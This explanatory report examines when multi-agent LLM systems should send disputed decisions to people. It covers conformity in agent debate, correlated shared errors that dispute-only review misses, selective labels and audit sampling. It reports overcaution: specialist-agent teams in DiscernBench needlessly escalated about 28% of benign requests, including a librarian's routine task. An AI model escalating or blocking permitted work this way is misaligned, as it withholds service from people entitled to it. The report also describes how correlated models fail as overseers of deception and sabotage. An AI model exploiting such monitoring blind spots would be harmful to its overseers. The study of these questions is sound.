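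Both tests measure whether people disagree about a comment, not whether reviewing it improves the decision. Shah and colleagues' work on chest X-rays has shown that the cases people disagree about can differ from the cases where review helps. If a comment divides the raters because their values differ, two arbiters might well reach opposite decisions. The platform would need a clearer policy or a panel of reviewers to get a consistent answer.

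### Should the agents try again first?

Divergent disagreement was by far the most common state in both tests, and the scheme's default response to it is to seek more context or run another round of deliberation. How much human time the scheme saves therefore depends largely on whether agents can settle these cases among themselves.

Agents can often settle a disagreement themselves when the problem has a checkable answer. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes three agents working on a number sequence, whose first answers are 17, 17 and 13. After they read each other's reasoning, the first agent notices an arithmetic error and changes its answer to 13, which gives the correct answer a majority. A router that accepted the first majority would have chosen the wrong answer.

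Ruan and colleagues' remedy is to accept an answer only if it keeps its majority for a set number of rounds. On a set of school mathematics problems, three agents got 85% right when the system accepted the first majority and about 98% when the majority had to last two rounds. Requiring three or four rounds took longer and did not improve accuracy.

The method assumes that agents can recognise better reasoning. Ruan and colleagues tested this by having a weaker model, Llama 3.1-8B, and a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, read each other's work. On competition mathematics, Llama's accuracy rose from 3% to 54%, while DeepSeek-R1 changed only 10 of its 90 answers and improved slightly. Agents can check each other's steps in mathematics, which gives correct arguments an advantage over popular ones.

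Nguyen and colleagues' medical agents also voted a second time, after each had read a coordinator's short report summarising the three analyses. They were unanimous more often in this round, but their agreement was a worse guide to accuracy. When a wrong answer was paired with a right one, the wrong answer had less agreement in only 54% to 57% of pairs, barely better than chance.

A unanimous final vote can come from agents who agreed from the start or from agents who agreed only after discussion. On the English questions, unanimous final answers were right 81% to 94% of the time when the agents had also been unanimous before the discussion, but only 58% to 63% of the time when the first vote had been two to one. When the dissenting agent was the only one with the right answer, it switched to the majority's wrong answer in 59% to 72% of cases.

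In the expense example, where a review cost $5 and a wrong decision $20, the threshold for acting without review was a 75% chance of being right. Suppose 100 such disputes begin with a two-to-one split and end in unanimity. Escalating them all would cost $500 in reviews. Accepting the new consensus would leave 37 to 42 wrong answers, which would cost $740 to $840. If the arbiter is always right, the cost rule still favors escalating these cases, even though the agents now agree.

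The router can avoid this mistake by recording the first votes. Nguyen and colleagues compared the first and final votes for Qwen3-32B on the English questions. The system answered the 80% of questions with the most agreement and left the rest to a clinician. The error rate among the answers it kept was 10.2% when the first vote determined the ranking and 15.5% when the final vote did. Ranking by the final vote therefore produced about 42 more errors per 1,000 questions, with the same number of human reviews.

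### Persuasion or conformity?

An agent that changes its vote may have found a better argument, followed the others, or simply been inconsistent. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separates these possibilities using five GPT-4o agents, which disagreed on 1,048 of 4,900 exam questions. The agents reconsidered their answers under three conditions: alone, after seeing only the others' answers, and after seeing the others' full reasoning. When reconsidering alone, they kept their original answer in only 3,277 of 5,200 cases. Since more than a third of the answers were unstable without any influence from other agents, a router should not assume that every change of vote reflects something the agent has learned.

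Conformity also depends on model size. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), each model faced seven peers, and the researchers varied how many sided with the model against a wrong answer. With no allies, small models of up to 4 billion parameters gave in 27.8% of the time, compared with 7.1% for models of 27 billion or more. A single ally made the large models slightly more independent but did not help the small ones, which held out reliably only once the allies approached a majority. A team of small models is therefore the least likely to preserve a lone correct objection through a second round.

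A model may still encode an objection after the agent stops voicing it. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of agents that had given in to the majority in every round. The premise behind their original answer was still detectable in the third round, though more weakly than in the first. An ordinary router receives only the votes and the text, so it would count these agents as part of the consensus.

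The effect of discussion also depends on the type of question. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates among open-weight models from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B. On medical questions, discussion turned a wrong majority into a right one in 56% of debates and did the reverse in 0.4%, but the initial majority was wrong in over 90% of these debates, so there were few right majorities to spoil. On moral questions, for which the dataset supplies an accepted answer, discussion corrected a wrong majority in 3.25% of debates and spoiled a right one in 12.25%. An agent in a correct minority failed to change the outcome in 28.75% of the moral debates and succeeded in 1.88%.

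These results somewhat support sending convergent disagreements to a person by default, without another round. If agents are weighing the same facts differently, they have few errors to find in each other's reasoning, and an agent that changes its vote is more likely to be conforming. But the moral questions had accepted answers, so they are an imperfect stand-in for real conflicts of value.

### Telling agents not to conform

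Developers can try to prevent conformity by writing better instructions for the second round. Sheshanarayana and Magar (2026) do this in *DiscernBench*, which tests whether agents know when to comply with a request, refuse it or escalate it. Its 600 scenarios are based on incident reports from fields such as aviation and emergency management, and each has four versions of the request. In one, a manager assigns a pilot to a night passenger flight although he has not completed the night training for that type of aircraft. The right response is to refuse, since the pilot can see the problem and has the standing to say no.

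Three specialist agents consider each request. One looks for policy breaches, another for hidden harm, and the third for decisions that need a higher authority. If their recommendations differ, each sees the others' reasons and reconsiders. Their instructions are not to change their answers "merely to create agreement", and to revise only if another agent points out a concrete fact that affects their own area. The instructions also include the line "Disagreement itself is not evidence." A final agent then makes the decision, with instructions not to escalate just because the specialists disagreed.

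Sheshanarayana and Magar removed the second round for three models. Needless escalations rose from 23.7% to 26.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 41.9% to 42.8% for Phi-4, and fell slightly for Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy dropped by about 3 points for Gemini, barely changed for Phi-4 and rose by 11 points for Llama. The second round therefore saved little human time and made Llama's decisions much worse. The comparison is not exact, because the prompts for the shorter version were worded somewhat differently. The researchers also did not test a second round without the warning against conformity, so the warning's effect is unknown.

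Who combined the recommendations mattered more. Across eight models, a single agent escalated 3.8% of the cases that did not need it, while the team of specialists escalated 28.3%. For every 1,000 such cases, the team would send a person about 245 more. The final agent often gave one specialist's concern more weight than the other two recommendations. Mistral-Small-24B escalated in 69.8% of the cases where only one specialist recommended it, but followed a lone recommendation to comply in 0.2%. In one scenario, an analyst asks a librarian to find some reports, which is the librarian's job. Two specialists recommended helping, but the system, running on Qwen-2.5-32B, escalated the request because the third raised a concern about oversight.

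A plain majority vote on the specialists' first recommendations reduced needless escalations for Mistral-Small-24B from 45.7% to 15.3% and raised its accuracy from 57% to 68%. These scores exclude 263 of the 2,400 cases, which the vote left unresolved, mostly because all three specialists disagreed. Even if all 263 went to a person, people would still receive far fewer cases than the final agent sent them.

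A second round is most useful when agents can check each other's work or obtain a missing fact. If the first vote is unanimous, the system can usually skip the second round. Nguyen and colleagues found that doing so changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points and cut the average number of model calls from nine to between 4.5 and 7. If the first vote is split, discussion may improve the answer, but the router should still treat the case as a dispute unless the discussion has produced something the router can verify, such as a corrected calculation or a clearer receipt.

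## Which mistakes does a review of disputes miss?

When the agents vote unanimously, the router usually accepts their answer without sending it to a human, as it did for most of the abstracts that Hilkenmeier and colleagues' three models screened. A router that escalates only disputes therefore misses shared errors, in which the agents agree on the same wrong answer. A better arbiter would not catch these errors, because the arbiter never sees them.

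### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose two agents answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong with probability e. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong with probability e × e. In practice, agents tend to fail on the same cases, and the error correlation φ (phi) measures how strongly. It is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the agents always fail together. For two agents with the same error rate,

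φ = (P(both wrong) − e²) / (e(1 − e))

The top line is how far the rate of joint failure exceeds what independence would give, and the bottom line is the largest value this excess can take. Rearranging gives

P(both wrong) = e² + φe(1 − e)

A dispute occurs when exactly one agent is wrong. The first agent is wrong alone with probability e − P(both wrong), which simplifies to e(1 − e)(1 − φ). The same is true of the second agent, so

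P(dispute) = 2e(1 − e)(1 − φ)

When two agents both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they give the same answer, so every such case is a shared error. Suppose both agents decide whether to accept each of 1,000 expense claims, and each agent is wrong on 10% of them.

| Outcome | Independent errors (φ = 0) | Correlated errors (φ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents right | 810 | 864 |
| Disputes, which go to a person | 180 | 72 |
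| Shared errors, which go to nobody | 10 | 64 |

The agents are equally accurate in both columns. With correlated errors, the arbiter has 60% fewer cases to decide, but more than six times as many mistakes get through. If a review costs $5, a wrong decision costs $20 and the arbiter is always right, a company whose agents err independently pays $900 for reviews and $200 for errors, or $1,100 in total. With correlated errors, it pays $360 for reviews and $1,280 for errors, or $1,640 in total, which is $540 more.

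A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.60 between a Claude Sonnet and a Gemini model on oversight tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. Both models were wrong on about a quarter of the items. The researchers chose tasks that models find hard, so both error rates were much higher than 10%, but the models still often failed together even though they come from different companies.

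The number of disputes does not show how many errors the agents share. Two independent agents that were each wrong on only 3.7% of cases would also produce about 72 disputes per 1,000, but with one or two shared errors instead of 64. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) prove more generally that nobody can tell from the agents' verdicts how often both are wrong without knowing some of the right answers.

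They also give the formula for agents with different error rates, p₁ and p₂:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The share of cases that both agents get wrong cannot exceed the lower of their two error rates. For agents with error rates of 10% and 5%, it is 0.5% if their errors are independent and can be as high as 5% if they are not.

In the example, disagreement from a second agent exposes 90% of an agent's errors if the two agents' errors are independent and 36% if they are correlated. Gorbett and colleagues measured this share for pairs of models judging whether claims were true. They counted an error only when a model accepted a false claim. On average, the second model exposed 39% or 43% of the more accurate model's errors, depending on the method. The verdicts came from probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer.

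### When there are many possible answers

Most work for agents is not a yes-or-no question. If the task is to read the total on a receipt, two wrong agents may give different totals, and the router will then see a dispute. Let s be the chance that two wrong agents give the same wrong answer. Then

P(shared error) = s × P(both wrong)

When both agents are wrong but give different answers, the case becomes a dispute. If s is 0.6 in the correlated example, the 64 cases in which both are wrong split into about 38 shared errors and 26 extra disputes, which raises the total number of disputes to 98. More of the mistakes then reach a person, but the 26 extra cases are difficult because neither agent is right. If one agent reads $80, the other reads $800 and the receipt shows $88, an arbiter who picks one of the two answers will be wrong.

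The chance that two wrong agents pick the same wrong option, s, shrinks as the number of options grows, but much less than it would if they chose at random. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. For 349 models on a second set of questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

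In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Most of the models that don't know an answer can evidently settle on the same plausible but wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the majority vote was wrong even though some model was right.

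Free-form answers also make it harder to decide what counts as agreement. Two agents may describe the same mistaken conclusion in different words, or reach different conclusions in reports that look alike. The router therefore has to compare meanings, and any mistake in that comparison changes which cases reach the person.

### How often do whole groups of models fail?

Adding more agents does less to expose errors than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the set. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

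effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges, the effective number of independent votes is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. A router that treats a 9–0 vote as nine independent confirmations will therefore be far too confident.

Even this kind of calculation can understate the risk, because it uses only the correlations between pairs of models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but the models seem to all fail on the same problem more often than comparing them in pairs would suggest.

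Models are also less likely to all fail on a question that offers answer options, because one of them can pick the right option by luck. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without options, every model failed on the same 12.7% of them. A router might still detect a dispute on many of those, because the wrong answers can differ, but the arbiter would have to find the right answer without help from any agent.

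*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models were all wrong on 6 of 46 science questions, though it notes that some of these may be mistakes in the answer key. When GPT-4.1 and the Claude models gave the same wrong answer, their confidence was usually high, averaging about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude. Adding a confidence threshold to the router would therefore probably not have caught most of these errors. However, the sample is very small, and the tendency to pick the same wrong option was not statistically significant.

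If agents share errors, asking them more often mostly repeats the errors. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five open models: Gemma-3-4B, GPT-oss-20B, GPT-oss-120B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. Each model answered every question 25 times, giving 125 votes per question. The researchers combined the votes in five ways, such as by simple majority or by weighting each vote by the model's confidence. On four sets of yes-or-no questions, no method was consistently more accurate than a single answer.

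The worst results came from 35 very hard expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each model's majority answer was right on only 9% to 29% of them, when a coin flip would get 50%. The exam's developers selected questions that earlier models had failed, so these results overstate how often a majority is wrong in ordinary work. The other three sets had only 100 questions each. On mathematics problems, which can have many wrong answers, the models gave the same wrong answer on 53% of the questions that more than one of them got wrong.

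The researchers then gave the models a test with no right answers, showing them 10,000 strings of random characters and telling them to choose A, B, C or D. Agreement between some pairs of models was still as high as 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that models share habits of response as well as facts and misconceptions. The experiment does not show how many errors on real questions come from those habits.

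Better models make fewer shared errors overall, but disputes may expose a smaller proportion of the errors they do make. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer, even when they came from different companies. If the two expense agents improve from a 10% to a 5% error rate while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.6 to 0.8, shared errors fall from 64 to about 40 per 1,000. But disputes fall from 72 to 19 per 1,000, so the second agent exposes only 19% of the first agent's errors, down from 36%.

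### Would different models or roles solve the problem?

Choosing agents that differ is the usual way to reduce shared errors, but it helps only modestly, because models from different companies tend to make errors that are only modestly less correlated. In June 2026 Chen compared 15 models on a mix of fairly easy questions and found an average correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. On a harder set the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

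In November, Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families reduces shared errors, using 15 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J families. With one type of probe, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so choosing pairs by testing them would matter far more than choosing them by family.

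The formula shows why the gain is so small. For two expense agents with 10% error rates, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts shared errors from 42 to 33 per 1,000 cases. If the agent from the other family has a 15% error rate, shared errors rise back to 43. A company that replaces a good second agent with a weaker one for the sake of variety may gain nothing and will have more disputes to review.

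Using different models can still help. Chen found that, among models of similar quality, a group with less correlated errors outperformed one with more correlated errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models from different families discussed a problem, and using several models brought the largest gain. It also describes an experiment in which a team of agents improved when the stronger model checked the weaker model's plan and got worse when the two models swapped roles. Using one model for all three roles brought no gain.

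Different roles for a single model are easier to set up, but their effect varies greatly with the task. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) measured how strongly the errors of an advocate, a domain expert and a sceptic were correlated. The correlation between the sceptic's and the advocate's errors was 0.98 on one dataset and 0.29 on another. Between the advocate and the domain expert, it ranged from 0.67 to 0.93 across all datasets. Telling an agent to be sceptical can therefore make its errors more independent, but a team would have to measure this on its own cases.

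Using different roles or model families also doesn't help when the evidence itself is wrong. If a hotel prints the wrong date on a bill, every agent that reads the bill correctly will report the wrong date. A booking record might reveal the error. This is why Denisov-Blanch and colleagues recommend adding a way to check answers, such as a search, a tool or human feedback, or training models on separate data.

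Software engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and the versions vote on each result. John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in 1986 that independently written versions failed together more often than expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated their experiment with 23 AI models and three programming languages. Voting improved reliability on average, but failures were concentrated in a few kinds of bug that recurred in programs that looked different. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) therefore measures how differently programs are written separately from whether they fail on the same inputs.

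### Why the record looks better than the work

A company that reviews only disputes will probably judge its agents by those reviews. It knows which agent was wrong in each dispute, and it counts the agreed cases as correct because it has no complaint about them. In the example with correlated errors, the arbiter finds 36 mistakes by each agent, so the company's records show each agent as 96.4% accurate, when the true figure is 90%. After arbitration the system appears to be 100% accurate, although it has made 64 mistakes.

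If the agents' errors were independent, each agent would appear 91% accurate. A manager comparing the two pairs would prefer the pair with correlated errors, because it seems more accurate and needs less review.

People can easily mistake agreement for confirmation. In *Why consensus is not verification*, an article for the Thomson Reuters Institute, Engelland (2026) cites Denisov-Blanch and colleagues and warns that agreement between models can reflect shared blind spots. But later in the article, Engelland tells executives that when their AI advisers agree, "that's your green light."

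Medical statisticians call the underlying mistake discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. A laboratory compares a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one. It sends only the samples on which the two tests disagree to a third test, the resolver, and then corrects the results. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, gives an example with 220 people in its 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests.

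The two tests agree on 211 people and disagree on 9. The resolver, a reference standard (the best available method of finding out who has the condition), matches the new test in 8 of the 9 disagreements. Correcting the results for those 9 people raises the new test's apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. But reference results for all 220 people show that both tests were wrong on 7 of the 211 they agreed on, including 6 people whose condition they both missed. The new test finds 45 of the 46 people with the condition (98%) according to the corrected results, but it actually finds 44 of 51 (86%).

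The FDA adds that even a coin flip would improve the apparent agreement if a laboratory used it as the resolver. Something similar happens with two agents on a yes-or-no task. The arbiter rules against exactly one agent in each dispute, so 72 disputes always produce 72 recorded errors, an average of 36 per agent. The average recorded accuracy is therefore 96.4% whether an expert, a beginner or a coin flip decides the disputes.

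*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, also notes that researchers typically advise against discrepancy analysis because its estimates are biased. Some laboratories still use it. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* describes further tests on 62 discrepant results and reports that agreement on positive results "improved to 95.3%". *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* is more careful. It reports a third test on 86 disagreements but does not change any result, because the third test could also be wrong and had covered only the disputed samples.

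### Learning from the cases that people saw

The same gap in the records causes problems when a company uses them to train a router or an agent. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody finds out whether they would have returned to court, so a model that predicts missed court dates can learn only from the defendants whom judges released.

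D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the problem also affects evaluation, because the data come from the decision system that people want to improve. Here that system is the router, which chooses which cases to escalate, so the records contain no evidence about its most common decision, to accept an answer when the agents agree.

Statisticians can often correct a skewed sample by giving extra weight to the kinds of cases that are scarce in it. But this requires at least a few labelled cases of each kind, and a router that never escalates cases on which the agents agree provides no labels for them. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn that standard corrections often fail for selective labels, even when the data include everything that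 influenced the earlier decisions.

One proposal is to use expert judgement to fill in some of the missing labels. If experts consistently make the same decision on a certain kind of case, the model can treat that decision as the label. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a related method in simulations based on a child-welfare hotline, where the outcome is known only if staff decide to look into a call. The method gave the best results in every simulation except those designed to show where it fails. The equivalent for AI agents would be to treat their agreement as the truth, but this would still miss any errors the agents share.

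Suppose the company retrains both expense agents on the 1,000 settled claims, and they learn every recorded answer perfectly. They will learn from the 72 disputes that the arbiter settled, so their accuracy on similar claims will rise from 90% to 93.6%. But they will also learn the 64 shared errors as correct answers. The agents will then agree on all such claims and their recorded accuracy will reach 100%, so the company will have no disputes that could reveal the remaining mistakes. Real training is less exact but will tend in the same direction.

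A router retrained on these records has a similar problem if they mark every agreed answer as right. It will learn that agreement guarantees accuracy, and may start to ignore other warning signs, such as a blurred receipt. Kiyani and colleagues' router guards against this by making some requests for help at random.

### When one group's cases cause fewer disputes

Shared errors may be more common for some groups of people than for others. For example, the company's agents might process 1,000 claims from its head office and 1,000 from a foreign branch, with each agent wrong on 10% of each set. Their errors are independent on the head office claims, but on the branch claims they misunderstand the same words on the receipts, so their error correlation is 0.6.

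| | Head office | Foreign branch |
|---|---|---|
| Claims sent to a person | 180 | 72 |
| Recorded accuracy of each agent | 91% | 96.4% |
| Wrong decisions left after review | 10 | 64 |

Employees at the branch receive more than six times as many wrong decisions, although the agents are equally accurate for both groups. But the company records fewer errors at the branch, so the agents appear to work better there. A manager who moved reviewers to where more errors are recorded would take them away from the employees who most need them.

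The example is hypothetical, but uneven labelling is common in other fields. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists research on selective labels in fields including medical testing, hiring, policing and content moderation. If doctors order fewer tests for one group of patients, more of that group's illness will go unrecorded, and a model that treats untested patients as healthy will learn to miss it. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that models trained on such records can be prone to systemic discrimination.

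Having several independent organisations make the decision may not help the people affected. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% or so expected if the rankings had been random and unrelated. The simulation did not compare demographic groups, and some of these applicants may have been unsuitable. But if one model underrated an applicant, the next would often have done so too.

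### Checking the cases nobody disputed

The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate a test's accuracy by resolving only the cases on which it disagrees with another test. It requires resolving those cases with a reference standard and applying the same standard to at least some of the cases on which the tests agree. For AI agents, this means having people review an audit sample, a random selection of cases that includes those on which the agents agreed.

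In the example with correlated errors, the agents agree on 928 claims and are wrong on 64 of them, or 6.9%. A random sample of 200 agreed claims would contain about 14 errors. If the errors were independent, 10 of 820 agreed claims would be wrong, and a sample of 200 would contain two or three.

The audit also lets the company correct its records. If 14 of 200 agreed claims are wrong, the company can estimate that about 65 of all 928 are. Adding the 36 errors each agent made in disputes gives about 101 errors per agent, so the estimated accuracy is 89.9%, close to the true 90%. With 14 errors in 200, the true share of wrong agreed claims could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 11%. Even if the sample contained no errors, up to about 1.5% of agreed claims could still be wrong.

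At $5 per review, checking 200 agreed claims costs $1,000, and correcting 14 errors at $20 each saves only $280. The main benefit is learning whether the agents' errors are independent, which the company can't tell without checking some agreed claims. If each wrong decision cost $100 instead of $20, reviewing all 928 agreed claims would cost $4,640 and prevent $6,400 in losses. With independent errors, there would be 820 agreed claims, and reviewing them all would cost $4,100 and prevent $1,000 in losses.

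These figures assume that the reviewer makes no mistakes. That assumption matters more for agreed answers than for disputes because most agreed answers are right. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time would catch about 61 of the 64 shared errors but also change 43 right answers to wrong ones. In the audit sample, this reviewer would report about 23 errors instead of 14. A second check of every reported error would remove many of the false alarms.

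A company that serves different groups should sample each one separately. If the foreign branch submits only 5% of all claims, a sample of 200 would include about ten of its claims. With an error rate of 6.9%, those ten would probably contain one error or none, too few to reveal the problem.

Some shared errors can be found without a person. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a statement and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The expense agents could be asked whether a claim complies with the policy and whether it breaches the policy. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found that this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers on three datasets. It misses shared errors when the agents are consistently wrong, for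 example if both say that 61 is larger and deny that it is smaller.

A company can also start with the agreed cases that seem most likely to be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the models' internal activity and used it to rank the claims that both models had accepted by how likely they were to be false. In the top tenth, 31% to 48% of claims were false, compared with 5% to 18% in a random selection. A simpler probe, trained only to recognise true statements, ranked the claims even better. But the detector was much less reliable on kinds of data it had not been trained on, and most companies cannot read the internal activity of the commercial models they use.

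Ranked review finds more errors for the same amount of work, but it cannot show how many remain, because the top-ranked cases are not typical. To measure its shared errors as well as correct them, a company also needs to review a random sample of cases.

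## Do decisions improve when people take the hard cases?

Human arbiters can be less accurate than the AI overall and still improve its decisions, if they are right more often than the AI on the cases they receive. Researchers call it complementarity when people and AI together decide better than either does alone. Two large experiments have tested for it, one on fact-checking and one on eight tasks that are hard for both people and models.

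### Checking 1,918 sentences

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had people and an AI check 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written for users in late 2023 and early 2024. Specially trained raters had already supplied the right answers.

The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations and give a verdict. It checked each sentence 50 times. The team discarded badly formatted runs, which left about 33 per sentence, and took the majority verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict, and sentences with a confidence of 62% or less went to people. This routing worked much like a vote among agents, except that all the runs came from one model.

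The 475 people came from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for research, and the team did not select them for fact-checking skill. Each sentence received 5.5 human judgements on average, and the majority decided.

| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 least confident |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| People on the 280, AI on the rest | 89.3% | 71.3% |

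The paper's appendix gives the people's score on all sentences as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, but both figures are below the AI's. On the 280 uncertain sentences, people gave about 200 right answers and the AI about 169. Giving these sentences to people therefore added about 30 right answers, which accounts for the whole gain of 1.6 points.

Most of the remaining errors were on sentences that nobody reviewed. The figures imply that the AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it decided alone, while people were wrong on about 80 of the ones they reviewed. Even perfect arbiters would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

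The gain also took about 61 hours of raters' time, or two hours for each additional right answer. This assumes that raters judged the 280 uncertain sentences at their usual rate of about 25 judgements an hour. By the cost rule, the work is worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong verdict is worth more than two hours of a rater's time. A team could use less time by asking fewer people about each sentence, but individual raters were less accurate than the majority.

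Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. A range of thresholds below 74% also gave better results than the AI alone, so the gain did not depend on choosing exactly 62%.

### What should the arbiter see?

A person who receives an uncertain case could save time by using the AI's research. But the AI is wrong on about 40% of these cases, so its research could also mislead them. To test this, the team compared nine kinds of assistance with no assistance, using a separate group of about 72 people for each. Some groups saw only what the AI had found on the web, while others also saw its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence.

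Only one kind of help significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences. People who saw the search results and the AI's selected quotations, but not its conclusions, were individually right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for people who had no help. Their accuracy was 79.3% against 71.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and 64.0% against 61.5% on sentences it had judged wrongly. The latter difference was not significant.

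When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did even better on the sentences it had judged correctly, at 86%. But they did significantly worse than unassisted people on the ones it had judged wrongly, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. People over-relied on the AI, following it when they would have done better without it. Neither warnings in several places on the display that the AI could be wrong nor double hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy prevented this.

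In a further round with more raters per sentence, the majority answer among people who saw the evidence was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. These raters were slower, at about 15 judgements an hour, but they corrected more of the AI's errors. With the same number of judgements per sentence, each additional right answer would have taken about an hour and a half, compared with two hours for people without help.

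Some of that improvement probably came from practice, because people who had taken part in earlier rounds could join this one. In a later round with practised raters, individual accuracy on the 280 sentences was 74.1% without help. Showing these raters the evidence raised overall accuracy only from 90.3% to 90.5%. Showing them everything, including the verdict and the confidence score, reduced their accuracy on the 280 sentences to 70.0%.

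Arbiters who see the same kind of case every week resemble the practised raters more than the new ones. A company that tests its review screen on beginners may therefore choose a display that makes its staff less accurate once they have more experience. It would need to repeat the test as they gain that experience.

### Eight harder tasks

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues published a broader test, in a project that Rishub Jain also led. It used 3,957 items from eight datasets. Some items involved judging whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a dangerous instruction, or whether an agent's work log showed sabotage. Others involved cultural knowledge, logic puzzles, or guessing which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. The researchers looked for tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, because people can add little when the AI is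 almost always right.

Between July and August, 416 people recruited through Prolific made 35,613 judgements. Each item received three judgements without help and three with each of two kinds of help. The most common of the three answers counted as the people's answer. The researchers compared these answers with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

They define two quantities:

opportunity = P(people right and AI wrong)

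risk = P(people wrong and AI right)

Opportunity is the share of cases on which a person's answer would correct the AI, and risk is the share on which it would spoil a right answer. For Sonnet and people without assistance, the results per 1,000 items were:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 498 | 127 (opportunity) |
| People wrong | 155 (risk) | 220 |

Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the items and people alone on 62.5%. A perfect router, which always picks a right answer if there is one, would add the 12.7% that only people got right, for a total of 78.0%. No router could get the other 22% right, because both sources were wrong. In general, a perfect router beats the better source by the smaller of the opportunity and the risk.

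A real router escalates some cases from both of these cells, so its accuracy is

P(AI right) + share of cases corrected − share of cases spoiled

Escalating every case to a person would correct 127 wrong decisions per 1,000 and make 155 correct ones wrong, a net loss of 28. To improve on Sonnet, the router has to escalate more of the 127 than of the 155, without access to the correct answers.

People's errors overlapped less with the models' errors (a correlation of 0.41) than Sonnet's and Gemini's errors did with each other (0.60). On the items set aside for testing, a perfect router between the two models would reach 74.9% accuracy, while one between a model and people would reach 78.1% or 79.1%, depending on the model. People also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although Gemini was more accurate than people overall. A second opinion can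 therefore help even when it comes from a less accurate source, if that source makes different errors.

On all eight datasets, people also correctly answered some questions that both models got wrong, so they could catch some shared errors if those cases reached them.

### Why the routers gained so little

The routers used different signals, including the models' stated confidence and the agreement among five answers from the same model. Some picked whichever source was more confident, while others escalated cases below a confidence threshold or predicted how likely each source was to be right. The thresholds and predictions were fitted on one part of the data and tested on the rest, including two datasets left out of the fitting entirely.

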